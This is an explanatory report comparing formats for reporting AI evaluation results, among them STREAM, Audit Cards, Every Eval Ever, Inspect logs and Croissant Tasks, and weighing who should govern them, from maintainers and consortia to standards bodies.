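# Who should control the formats used to report AI evaluation results

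## What a format for AI evaluation results fixes, and what controlling it means

To evaluate an AI model, someone gives it a set of tasks, scores its output and reports the result. A format for evaluation results is any agreed form for that report. It fixes which facts about the test to record, how to express them, and which ones the person reporting may leave out. Companies, government institutes and academic groups publish results in widely different forms. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) counted 31 different forms in a single collection. Several groups have proposed common formats, but none has become the standard, and nobody has settled who should control a standard format.

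### Who tests AI models, and who relies on the results

Many evaluations resemble exams, with multiple-choice questions that a computer can mark. Others set open-ended work, which human experts or a second AI model mark against a written guide. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, also lists propensity evaluations and human uplift studies. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Human uplift studies compare people who have a model's help with people who have, say, only an internet search. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, which many evaluators can reuse.

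A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort the evaluator makes to bring out the model's best performance. Rewording the instructions or letting the model reason for longer can raise the score a good deal, and weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless.

That matters most for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that these tests are a key part of AI companies' safety policies, the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

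Developers run many of these tests themselves and publish the results in a model report (also called a model card or system card), the document that accompanies a new model. Governments and third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop, run others. In July 2026 the American and British AI institutes jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows success rates with 95% confidence intervals on a benchmark that involves writing working exploits for known software flaws.

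Most people who rely on AI evaluation results had no part in producing them. These reusers include regulators deciding whether a model needs restrictions, hospitals choosing a product, researchers tracking progress and journalists checking a company's claim. What they can conclude depends on what the evaluator wrote down.

### One model, one benchmark, two scores

LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta, scored 63.7% on the MMLU benchmark under one testing program and 48.8% under another. MMLU is an exam of four-option multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, investigated after users noticed that LLaMA's score on the company's public leaderboard was far below the one Meta had published. It ran the same models through three programs: HELM, from Stanford University; the evaluation harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory; and the benchmark creators'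 own code. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the scores, shown here as percentages for three of the eight models.

| Model | HELM | EleutherAI harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

All three programs drew on the same questions and showed the model five worked examples first. The wording around the questions differed slightly. The harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The programs differed more in what they counted as the model's answer. The original code compared only the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, so a model could score a point even if it would have written something else. HELM took the text the model produced and required the right letter. The harness compared the probabilities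 of the four complete answers, letter and text together. Hugging Face did not measure how much of the gap came from the wording and how much from the scoring rule.

There is also no simple correction. Under the harness, LLaMA 65B scored below Falcon 40B, which it beats under the other two programs, while the weak GPT-NeoX 20B gained almost eight points. Anyone using these figures would choose a different model depending on which program produced them.

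Readers could have explained the gap if three things had been recorded: the testing program and its exact version, the full text sent to the model, and the rule for turning the model's output into an answer. The version matters because EleutherAI's contributors later rewrote their MMLU test to match the original code, so "MMLU, EleutherAI harness" can refer to two different tests. A record stating only "LLaMA 65B, MMLU, five examples, accuracy" would have been identical for all three programs.

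A score reported alone also doesn't show how much chance may have affected it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

Published results usually lack this kind of context. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 of them. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting that a second evaluator would need to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, the check covered only two settings, the randomness of the model's answers and their maximum length. The LLaMA discrepancy came to light because two parties had published scores, but only one party had done so for 98.2% of the pairs of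 model and benchmark in this collection.

### Checklists, schemas and logs

The common formats now on offer fall into three kinds, and they make different things comparable.

A reporting checklist lists the facts that a written evaluation report should state for human readers. STREAM, the checklist that McCaslin and colleagues drew up for chemical and biological tests, includes the number of questions, the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, the elicitation methods, and the result that would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out. An outsider can check several model reports against the same list to see what each omits, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports from spring 2025. This shows how complete the reports are relative to each other, but it does not make their scores comparable, because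 two developers can each describe their grading in full and still have graded differently. McCaslin and colleagues state explicitly that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test.

A record schema is a machine-readable definition of the fields, types and allowed values in a record of a result. Every Eval Ever, the schema by Batzner and colleagues, has fields for who ran the test, how they got access to the model, the settings, and whether a higher score is better or worse. A computer can search thousands of such records for results that share a testing program and settings.

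How a schema defines its fields affects whether results can be compared. For example, Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is 5.47 if the evaluator averages over tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes) and 8.79 if the evaluator averages over whole words. Both numbers come from the same underlying calculation. A schema with a field for "perplexity" but none for the unit would present them as if they measured the same thing. A schema also can't supply facts that nobody recorded. In 98% of the rows that Batzner and colleagues collected, the service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown.

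An evaluation log is the detailed file that testing software writes while it runs. According to *Log Files*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), logs from its testing program Inspect hold the task, the model, the settings, and every question with the model's answer and score. Logs let researchers compare runs question by question. When Batzner and colleagues reran some of Stanford's published HELM tests and compared the individual answers, they found that in one test the official run of a model returned empty answers, all scored zero, and that in another the two runs used different questions. The averages alone would have shown that the results differed, but not why. For this reason, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that publishing answers to individual questions should be the default, and they have put 10 million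 of them into one archive.

Logs have their own limits. Each testing program writes its own kind, so comparing results across programs requires software that converts one format into another. A log also contains the test questions, which an evaluator may have to withhold if they concern weapons or if publication would let developers train on them. In that case, an independent body can publish an attestation that it has seen the material. An Inspect log has room for free-form notes, but none of its main fields is for the purpose of the test or the score that would have been alarming. To judge a dangerous-capability result, a reader needs that information, which a checklist covers, as well as the answers in the log.

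### The powers that make up control

Controlling a format can mean any of six things: defining its fields, making them mandatory, deciding which changes to accept, running the validator, running the database of results, or owning the name and licence.

A format first defines the fields, because a fact without a field is hard to compare. Batzner and colleagues admitted a field only if an existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it. These criteria keep the schema practical, but they also mean that a fact nobody has yet published cannot get a field. What developers usually disclose therefore shapes the schema even if no developer takes part in the decision. Facts that don't meet the criteria are left out or go into an extension field, where users can add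 information the schema does not define. The format also fixes the values a field allows. The field for the evaluator's relationship to the developer has values such as first-party, third-party and collaborative, but none specifically for an outside evaluator whom the developer pays.

Schema designers can require anyone who files a record to fill in a particular field, but they cannot require anyone to file one. A regulator, a buyer or a scientific journal decides that. Batzner and colleagues require few fields because strict requirements would have excluded most existing results. As a result, the average fill rate for the randomness setting across their 31 formats is 23%.

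A format's maintainers are the people who accept or reject changes to it. In the Every Eval Ever project, a core group of maintainers makes the final decision on contested proposals. Maintainers have the most power over breaking changes, which make old records, or software written for them, stop working or change in meaning.

A validator is software that checks whether a record obeys the schema. Whoever runs it can tighten or loosen the rules in practice. The Every Eval Ever project's hosted validator makes checks beyond those in the version that contributors run on their own computers, and it warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. Rejecting those duplicates instead would change which records get in without changing the schema.

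Whoever runs the database decides which records enter, how to handle errors and what readers see first. Every Eval Ever's maintainers never overwrite an accepted record, but they can mark its accuracy as disputed and leave it in place. Others can control how the data is presented. Reuel and colleagues built a public site on top of this database, chose the size of disagreement that triggers a warning (5%) and wrote the plain-language view for policymakers.

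A format's licence determines whether dissatisfied users may copy it and develop their own version. The owner of the format's name decides whether they may use that name for their version, and without it they may struggle to persuade others to switch. The owner is usually the host, the organisation that houses the format and pays for its upkeep.

Different bodies can hold these powers. Suppose a researcher tests a model with Inspect and submits the result to Every Eval Ever. Britain's AI Security Institute controls the log format, Every Eval Ever's maintainers control the schema and the converter, Hugging Face stores the database, and a government might one day require the filing. Each depends on the others. Inspect's developers have already changed their default log from a text file to a binary one, and they urge users to read logs through Inspect's software because the underlying files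 vary. Anyone judging a format needs to ask who holds each power, because a description such as "community-governed" may be true of the schema but not of the validator or the name.

### Why the question is open

Little of this is settled yet. Every Eval Ever's schema is at version 0.2.2, and the first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Early in 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". In late November it was still seeking comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the US government's current term for AI.

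Few formats are compulsory. NIST's guidance and the testing framework that the White House completed in August 2026 are both voluntary. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the administration published neither the document nor its metrics, so outsiders could not tell which facts the companies would have to report. A format is easy to change while few people depend on it, and it becomes harder to change with every converter and database built around it.

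The companies whose models are tested are the main group that gains from keeping things as they are. A developer cites test results to argue that its model is safe, and can leave out unfavourable ones if the field for them is optional. McCaslin and colleagues describe a practice of reporting only results from models with safeguards in place, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone gets round them. A compulsory field stating which safeguards were active during testing would at least let readers see this.

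There is some evidence that developers disclose less than outside evaluators. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both a developer and an outside evaluator, Reuel and colleagues found that the developers' records included none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators' records. The sample is small and partly drawn from leaderboards, so it may miss settings that a developer stated elsewhere, and 16.6% is also low. But the difference is in the expected direction.

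The danger is capture, in which a standards process comes to serve one interested group at the expense of the people it was meant for. Shutting the companies out carries a different risk. They know which facts they can produce and when, and they alone hold many of the results, so a format they decline to fill in is of little use for reporting those results. STREAM drew on consultation with people from frontier AI companies and experts from government, academia and civil society. Whoever sets up such a format therefore has to decide which body should hold each of the six powers, and which of those powers the tested companies should have any say in.

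## The formats now on offer and who maintains them

At least nine formats for AI evaluation results exist. Four are reporting checklists: STREAM, Audit Cards, EvalCards and Eval Factsheets. Five hold data that software can read: Every Eval Ever, the logs of the Inspect testing program, OpenEval, Croissant Tasks and Evaluation Cards. In most cases the team that wrote the format still decides what it contains, and several teams expect to revise theirs. Someone deciding whether to adopt one of these formats or start another needs to know what each covers, who can change it and how likely it is to change.

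### Reporting checklists

STREAM covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 in 2025, with 28 criteria in six groups. Three criteria on the threat cover what the test measures and which danger it bears on, what a high or low score would show, and a sample question. Nine cover how the evaluator built, graded and scored the test, and three cover elicitation. The other 13 cover the model's performance, baselines such as human scores on the same test, and the interpretation of the results.

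Six of the nine grading criteria apply only to some tests, and none of the six applies to multiple-choice tests. If people grade the answers, the developer must describe the graders, the grading process and how much the graders agreed. If an AI model does the grading, the developer must name it, describe its instructions and state whether anyone checked its grades.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth one point. One criterion concerns how far a test score can show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. The table below, adapted from an example by McCaslin and colleagues, applies this criterion to a hypothetical developer's report that its model scored 52% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

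| Credit | What the developer writes about the 52% |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond the score |
| 0.5 | A low score on this test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills |
| 1 | The developer chose a threshold of 60% before testing, because science undergraduates score 60%. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks the skills. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has them and would call for more tests |

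For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges, a brief justification, and whether it set the ranges before or after the test. The justification doesn't have to be convincing, so a developer that set the threshold at 95% for a poor reason could still earn full credit, although outside experts could then see the choice and criticise it. If the developer states that the test plays little part in its safety assessment, meeting the minimum requirement is enough for full credit. A high STREAM score therefore does not show whether a model is safe.

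Another criterion concerns developers that report results only from models with safeguards in place. The developer must state which version of the model it tested, whether that version is identical to the released one, and whether all, some or almost none of the safeguards were active. To get full credit, a developer that tested only versions other than the released one must also estimate how much their abilities differ from the released model's.

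Only information in the model report counts. If a benchmark's creators published human scores in their own paper and the developer leaves them out of the report, the developer loses credit. McCaslin and colleagues chose this rule so that outsiders would have all the evidence in one place. Developers may leave out hazardous details if they confirm that an independent body has seen them and that body supplies an attestation.

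STREAM grew out of a checklist that Righetti, one of its authors, had written for reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each extended the checklist separately and merged their drafts. They sent the result to 23 outside experts and decided themselves how to handle the comments. They adapted or removed criteria that advisers, including people familiar with testing at major AI companies, had flagged as sensitive. To see whether different readers would reach the same grades, they had five people score two model reports with a near-final draft, and then clarified the wording.

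McCaslin and colleagues expected to update STREAM as the science of evaluation matured, but there is no sign that they have. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* still gave version 1 as the current one. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues compared STREAM with 15 other formats and listed no successor. This is only weak evidence that no revision exists, so a body that plans to adopt STREAM should ask McCaslin and colleagues whether one is under way.

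Audit Cards instead covers who carried out the evaluation and under what conditions. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (*Audit Cards*, 2025) derived the format from 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with ten experts. It has six features, and evaluators should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations throughout. An audit card can be a section of a model report. To see what evaluators already disclose, the four researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each feature, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

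| Feature | What the evaluator should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The goal and scope of the test, and what would make its results out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | The auditors' access to the model, and their time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
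| Integrity | How the auditors got the job and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Any independent review, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave any information under integrity, and developers wrote all three (one from Cohere and two from Google). The seven reports from outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute) scored zero. Independence is the main reason to trust an outside evaluator, yet readers of these reports could not check who had paid for the work. The scores reflect one team's reading and stop in February 2025, so practice may have improved since.

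Like STREAM, Audit Cards measures how complete the reporting is, so an evaluator that explains why nobody reviewed its work can get full marks for review. The two checklists differ most on method. Audit Cards refers readers to other guidance for the details of each kind of test, while STREAM gives those details for one kind.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter format for summarizing evaluations of general-purpose models. It is designed to address three problems that its 14 authors found in earlier work: reports that others cannot reproduce, reports that are hard to understand, and a lack of accountability. They issued a revised version on 26 October 2026, the most recent revision of any of the four checklists, and still call the format preliminary.

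Florian Bordes and four colleagues published Eval Factsheets in 2025 as a structured framework for documenting evaluations. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable alternative. It credits Eval Factsheets with considerable structure, but objects that people fill in the fields in ordinary prose and that nothing links the scores to the code or data that produced them. The same is largely true of the other three, so software cannot easily search completed checklists for comparable results.

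### Record schemas and evaluation logs

Every Eval Ever addresses that problem. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition. Hugging Face also launched a separate channel for the same kind of data that month, Community Evals, for reporting benchmark scores on its own site.

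Each Every Eval Ever record describes one evaluation run and has five blocks:

- The source: who produced the result, and whether the person filing it ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.
- The model: its name, and whether the evaluator used an online service or ran the model locally. The same model can give different answers on different services.
- The settings, such as the randomness of the answers and the number of attempts.
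- The results, with one entry per metric. Each entry shows the range of possible scores and whether higher is better, and it can include a margin of error.
- The individual questions and answers, in an optional separate file.

The schema requires little of this. A valid record needs the schema version, an identifier, a creation time, the source, the testing software, the model and the results. Each result needs the evaluation's name, the dataset, the score and a description of the metric. The test date, settings and margin of error are optional.

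The schema has fields for the three facts that would have explained LLaMA 65B's conflicting scores on the MMLU benchmark, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will be reported. The testing program is a required field, but a filer who doesn't know it can enter "unknown" for both name and version. The text sent to the model is optional. The rule that turns the model's output into an answer is required in the file of individual answers, but that file is itself optional.

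An evaluator who does supply the answer file must include the input, the model's output, how it was scored, and whether the exchange was a single question, a conversation or a task in which the model used tools. The record can also hold an identifier computed from the question and its reference answer, which lets researchers match a question across models even when different programs number it differently. Refusals and timeouts can go in a separate error field, so readers can tell them from wrong answers.

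Batzner and colleagues, who wrote the schema, come from universities and companies including IBM, Cisco and Meta. They gathered structured feedback from about 40 researchers and less structured feedback from about 110 more, including people who run leaderboards and write testing software. Anyone can propose a change, but the core maintainers make the final decision.

The schema's content is still far from stable. When the project reviewed version 0.2.2 in July 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* listed 79 open comments and none resolved. One reviewer pointed out that the schema cannot distinguish a model's score in one language from its average over all languages. Another asked how to record a system that passes work between several models, which the contributors plan to support in a later, more modular schema. A third proposed a required field stating whether the model ran locally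 or through an online service.

Even the field that shows whether the developer tested its own model is unclear. Batzner and colleagues list its values as first-party, third-party and "self", which means that the person filing the record produced the result. Reuel and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the schema, list "collaborative" instead of "self". An open request on the project's site asks for a clearer definition. Adopters of version 0.2.2 can expect the compulsory fields to change.

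The UK's AI Security Institute controls the format of the logs that Inspect writes. These logs are more complete than most records compiled afterwards, because nobody has to remember to write the facts down. Each log records the task, the model, the settings, the answers, the version of each software package, the steps the program followed, the timing, and the combined scores used when the model attempts a question several times. If an AI model marked the answers, the log can also show which model it was and what instructions it received.

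Whoever writes a log converter makes choices that affect the data. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for Inspect, Stanford's HELM and the EleutherAI harness. When an answer has no numerical score, the EleutherAI converter enters zero and marks the answer wrong. The HELM converter may produce no overall score if one summary file is missing. Someone who sees only the converted record could mistake the zero for a real failure by the model. Anyone reusing the data therefore has reason to check who maintains the converter as well as the schema, and to keep the original log.

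OpenEval is Jiang and colleagues' archive of answers to individual benchmark questions. It overlaps with Every Eval Ever's optional answer file, but Every Eval Ever starts from the overall score rather than the answers. The two teams are working together to add OpenEval's results to the Every Eval Ever database.

Croissant Tasks describes the test itself in a form that software can act on. A description can cover the input data, the expected output, the model or code, the computing environment, the metrics and any subtasks. The format extends Croissant, an existing standard for describing datasets, and its files are in a repository belonging to MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Three of the 11 authors are from Google DeepMind, including the project's contact.

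Its main idea is to separate the problem from the solution. The creator of a benchmark publishes a problem file with some parts filled in and others left as requirements. For MMLU, the file could link to the questions, require each answer to be a single letter from A to D and name accuracy as the metric. An evaluator then publishes a solution file with the model, its answers and its score, and software checks that the file meets every requirement. Each benchmark's creator can therefore decide which facts are compulsory, whereas in Every Eval Ever the maintainers decide.

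The format's usefulness depends on how carefully the creator writes the requirements. The simplified MMLU example from Benjelloun and colleagues would not explain the LLaMA discrepancy. It specifies a letter as the answer and "Accuracy" as the metric, but not whether the evaluator should take the letter the model writes or the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. A creator could add this to the description of the metric.

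Benjelloun and colleagues tested the Croissant Tasks format on five benchmark papers. An AI agent wrote a description of each paper in the format and captured 97.4% of the fields on average. A coding agent then tried to rebuild each evaluation from either the description alone or the paper alone. It implemented 97.1% of the metrics correctly from the descriptions and 90% from the papers. The whole difference came from one benchmark on brain scans, and the agent scored 100% either way on the other four. The team tried to reproduce only one model's results per paper and allowed the agent up to three prompts from a human. The experiment shows that the format can describe varied benchmarks, but it is too small to show that the descriptions work better than the papers. The specification was still a proposal in May 2026.

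Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues published in June 2026, mostly reuses data that others have collected. It takes results from Every Eval Ever and model details such as size and release date from community catalogues. Its benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to extract them from papers and online catalogues. The public site shows whether a result could be repeated, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score and whether other reports disagree.

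The format has only one field of its own, where a developer can state whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. Nobody had filled it in at the time of the study. The format's documentation score is low because there is little material to reuse. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the desired information, and only 211 of the 635 had a matching description from Auto-BenchmarkCards.

Evaluation Cards offers a solution to the problem of averages raised in the Every Eval Ever review. It places every score on a path with up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any collection it belongs to, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the metric. For example, the path for a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" shows that the score is for accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. A reader can see that the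 score does not cover the whole family.

Combining sources also requires deciding which names refer to the same thing. The name may be "gpt-4" in one source, "gpt-4-0613" in another and "OpenAI GPT-4" in a third. The project's software maps such variants to a single identity, so its maintainers decide which results belong to the same model. A mistake could make two different versions look like one model with inconsistent scores. Outsiders can propose changes to Evaluation Cards, and the project decides on them by consensus. They can also run their own copy of the site because the code is open.

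### Overlaps, links and gaps

The table shows who can change each format now. Where no separate body exists, that means the people who wrote it.

| Format | Kind | Maintainer | Who may change it | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Reporting checklist | McCaslin and colleagues | The authors | Version 1, 2025 |
| Audit Cards | Reporting checklist | Its four authors | The authors | 2025 |
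| EvalCards | Reporting checklist | Its 14 authors | The authors | Second version, October 2026 |
| Eval Factsheets | Reporting checklist | Its five authors | The authors | 2025 |
| Every Eval Ever | Record schema | EvalEval | Core maintainers, after public proposals | 0.2.2 |
| Inspect log | Evaluation log | UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Binary file by default |
| OpenEval | Archive of individual answers | Jiang and colleagues | The authors | 2026 |
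| Croissant Tasks | Record schema | Its 11 authors, in an MLCommons repository | Whoever controls the repository | Proposal, May 2026 |
| Evaluation Cards | Combined view of other records | EvalEval | The project, by consensus | June 2026 |

The four checklists overlap most. All of them record how an evaluation was done, so a developer that completed each one would repeat much of the same information. EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are also easy to confuse, but they are separate projects. EvalCards is a summary format, and Evaluation Cards is a site built on a database.

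Some of these projects also share authors. Anka Reuel is an author of Audit Cards, Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards, and Ruchira Dhar is an author of EvalCards and Evaluation Cards. About 20 people worked on both Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards. This overlap makes it easier to keep the formats compatible. But support from several of these projects is not the same as support from several independent groups, and a dispute within one team could affect more than one format.

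The different kinds of format work best together. When an AI model marks the answers to a test, for example, an Inspect log can show which model marked them and what instructions it had. The converter can copy both into an Every Eval Ever record, where a researcher can search for other tests marked the same way. Neither format has a dedicated field for whether human experts checked the marking, which STREAM requires the developer to report. Audit Cards adds who hired the evaluator. A body starting a new format could therefore use the Inspect log and the Every Eval Ever schema as they are and write only the questions that need a human answer, though it would then depend on the maintainers of both.

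The largest gap is in reporting human uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or get round its safeguards. Both matter for judging dangerous capabilities, and none of the nine formats covers them in as much detail as STREAM covers benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues discuss uplift studies briefly in an appendix but warn that meeting STREAM's criteria is not enough for either kind of test. Staufer and colleagues include both among the evaluations an audit can use. Their checklist would record the testers' expertise, time and access to the model, but leaves the method to other guidance.

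The record schemas fit these tests poorly because they assume a model answers a set of questions and receives a score. The result of an uplift study is a difference between two groups of people. To interpret it, a reader needs to know how many people took part, how much they already knew, how the researchers assigned them to groups, and what help the comparison group had. Red-teaming may have no fixed list of questions. If testers found two ways past a model's safeguards, the reader needs to know whether that took ten hours or a thousand, and what the testers counted as success.

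Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their schema only partly supports human preference judgements, tests involving images or sound, and systems in which several models interact. Evaluators can still put the details of an uplift study into an extension field, but two evaluators may use different names for the same fact, and software searching the database would not match the two entries.

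## Choosing who has the final say

Someone has to settle disagreements about a format. For example, a researcher might propose that every record of a dangerous-capability evaluation must state which safeguards were active during the test, and a developer might reply that it can't reveal this. The outcome depends on which organisation houses the format and how that organisation makes decisions. These are separate choices, since a government institute can leave the wording to outside volunteers, and a volunteer project can give one person a veto.

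### Four ways to settle a disagreement

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that computers use to exchange data, works by rough consensus. Its working groups have no formal membership and don't decide by counting votes. Anyone can join the mailing list, and people speak for themselves rather than for their employers. Scott Bradner's RFC 2026 (1996) sets out the formal steps, and Pete Resnick's RFC 7282 (2014) explains how to tell whether a group has agreed. In outline:

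1. Someone posts a draft, and the group raises objections.
2. The group answers each objection, either by changing the text or by explaining why it won't.
3. The chair judges whether any serious objection remains unanswered. If none does, the chair declares rough consensus, even if some people are still unhappy.
4. Everyone in the IETF gets at least two weeks to comment, and a steering group of senior engineers approves the draft or sends it back.
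5. Anyone who thinks the process ignored an objection can appeal, in the end to a separate board.

Resnick insists that the number of people on each side doesn't decide whether a group has rough consensus. A hundred people in favour and five against may not be rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. There may be rough consensus with only five in favour and a hundred against if somebody recruited the hundred to object and they offered no argument. Under this rule, the developer in the safeguards dispute would have to explain what harm the disclosure would do, and the group would have to answer. The rule's weak point is that it relies on a chair who knows the subject well enough to recognise a good reason and whom both sides trust.

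Formal standards bodies count votes by country. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI, called SC 42. Each country first settles its position in a national committee, which in the United States consists of organisations that pay to join. Delegates then negotiate a text, and member countries have twelve weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the voting countries on the committee approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A country that votes no must give a technical reason or its vote doesn't count. If 30 committee countries voted on the safeguards rule, eight votes against would block it, even though 73% were in favour.

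Many open-source projects leave final decisions to their maintainers, who try to agree and, if they can't, vote and record the result. This is quick and doesn't need a chair with special authority, but the maintainers also do most of the work and usually chose each other.

The simplest rule is to let one editor read every comment and then decide. HTML, the format for web pages, developed for years under one editor, Ian Hickson. A single editor can keep a long text consistent, which committees rarely manage. Someone who loses an argument with the editor can appeal to whoever appointed the editor, or copy the text and start a rival version.

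### Every Eval Ever's governance card

Every Eval Ever uses maintainer consensus. Batzner and colleagues set out its rules in a governance card, modelled on the process for the dataset format Croissant. The project has three roles. Core maintainers look after the repository, release new versions of the schema, review contributions and decide contested proposals. Contributors submit data, software or suggestions. Community reviewers are volunteer experts who comment on proposals in their field. One person can hold several roles, and a contributor can become a maintainer after several contributions if the community accepts them.

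Maintainers handle routine matters as they come in. These include bug fixes, records that pass validation, and new fields that don't affect old records. Breaking changes, the retirement of fields, new types of interaction and changes to the policy on duplicate records need three stages:

1. **Proposal.** A contributor opens a public request, or the maintainers raise the idea among themselves. They discuss what problem it solves and what the alternatives are.
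2. **Community review.** Discussion stays open until people have resolved their disagreements. Maintainers can ask outside experts for their views.
3. **Resolution.** Maintainers summarise the discussion and then accept the proposal, accept it with changes, postpone it or decline it. They aim for consensus. If they can't reach it, they take a majority decision, document it, and keep the dissenting views in the schema's changelog.

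Suppose a contributor proposed requiring each record to state whether the model ran locally or through an online service. Most existing records lack this information, so the proposal would probably count as a breaking change and go through all three stages. If the maintainers disagreed, a reader could check the changelog years later to see who opposed the requirement and why. Few standards projects record dissent alongside the decision, though doing so takes almost no effort.

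Under the division between routine and substantive changes, however, an optional new field for who paid the evaluator would be routine because it would break no old records, so maintainers could add or reject it without any community review. That field may matter more than most breaking changes to a reader deciding whether to trust a result. It would be better to also treat a change as substantive if it affects what readers can learn about the evaluator or the model.

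The card also has no procedure for removing a maintainer, no term limits and no quorum for majority decisions. Maintainers need not step aside when a decision concerns their employer's models, and nobody outside the group can hear an appeal. The review stage has no deadline, so a determined opponent could prolong a discussion until a proposal's supporters lose interest. The card does not specify who owns the name "Every Eval Ever" either. Three organisations host the coalition behind the project, and if they fell out, each could plausibly claim to carry it on.

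These are ordinary gaps for a young project, and Batzner and colleagues expect the rules to change. They had seen no disputes over contributed data when they wrote the card, so nobody had tested the procedure for handling one. A serious dispute could affect much of the database, because one source, alphaXiv, accounts for 71% of its evaluation runs.

### The candidate hosts

Six kinds of organisation could house a format. The entries below describe the typical case.

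| Host | Who decides | Who pays | Speed | Legal weight | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company or platform | Its staff | The company | Days or weeks | None | Competitors, and users who aren't customers |
| Industry consortium | Member organisations | Members, through fees | Months | None, though officials consult it | Reusers and small evaluators |
| Coalition of researchers or evaluators | Maintainers or member groups | Grants and members' employers | Weeks or months | None | Regulators, and anyone without spare time |
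| Government institute | Officials, after public comment | Taxpayers | Several months to a year | Usually voluntary guidance | Other countries |
| Formal standards body | National delegations, or organisations at IEEE | Fees, sales and experts' employers | Around three years | Strongest, because laws can cite it | Those who can't fund years of meetings |
| Neutral foundation | A board for money and the name, maintainers for content | Corporate members and donors | As fast as its maintainers | None | Those without a board seat |

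### Companies and industry consortia

A single company can start a format faster than anyone else, because it needs nobody's permission and can pay for the servers and staff. Hugging Face, for example, can fix a confusing field in its own channel for benchmark scores without persuading a committee. It can also end a project without asking anyone. In 2025 it retired the Open LLM Leaderboard, the ranking whose odd LLaMA scores it had investigated two years earlier. Anyone who builds on a company's format depends on that company's priorities, and competitors will hesitate to send it their results. Some formats later move out of a single company's control, as the transit data format GTFS did after starting at Google.

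A consortium spreads the cost and control of a format across an industry. MLCommons, which holds the Croissant repository, also runs the MLPerf tests of how fast hardware can train and run AI models. Companies that submit MLPerf results inspect each other's submissions before publication, and they have good reason to be thorough because a rival's inflated score costs them sales. This mutual checking is the best argument for an industry host, but it works because the companies compete on the results. With dangerous capabilities, every developer may prefer a format that lets it leave out an awkward result, and no competitor loses a sale when another does so.

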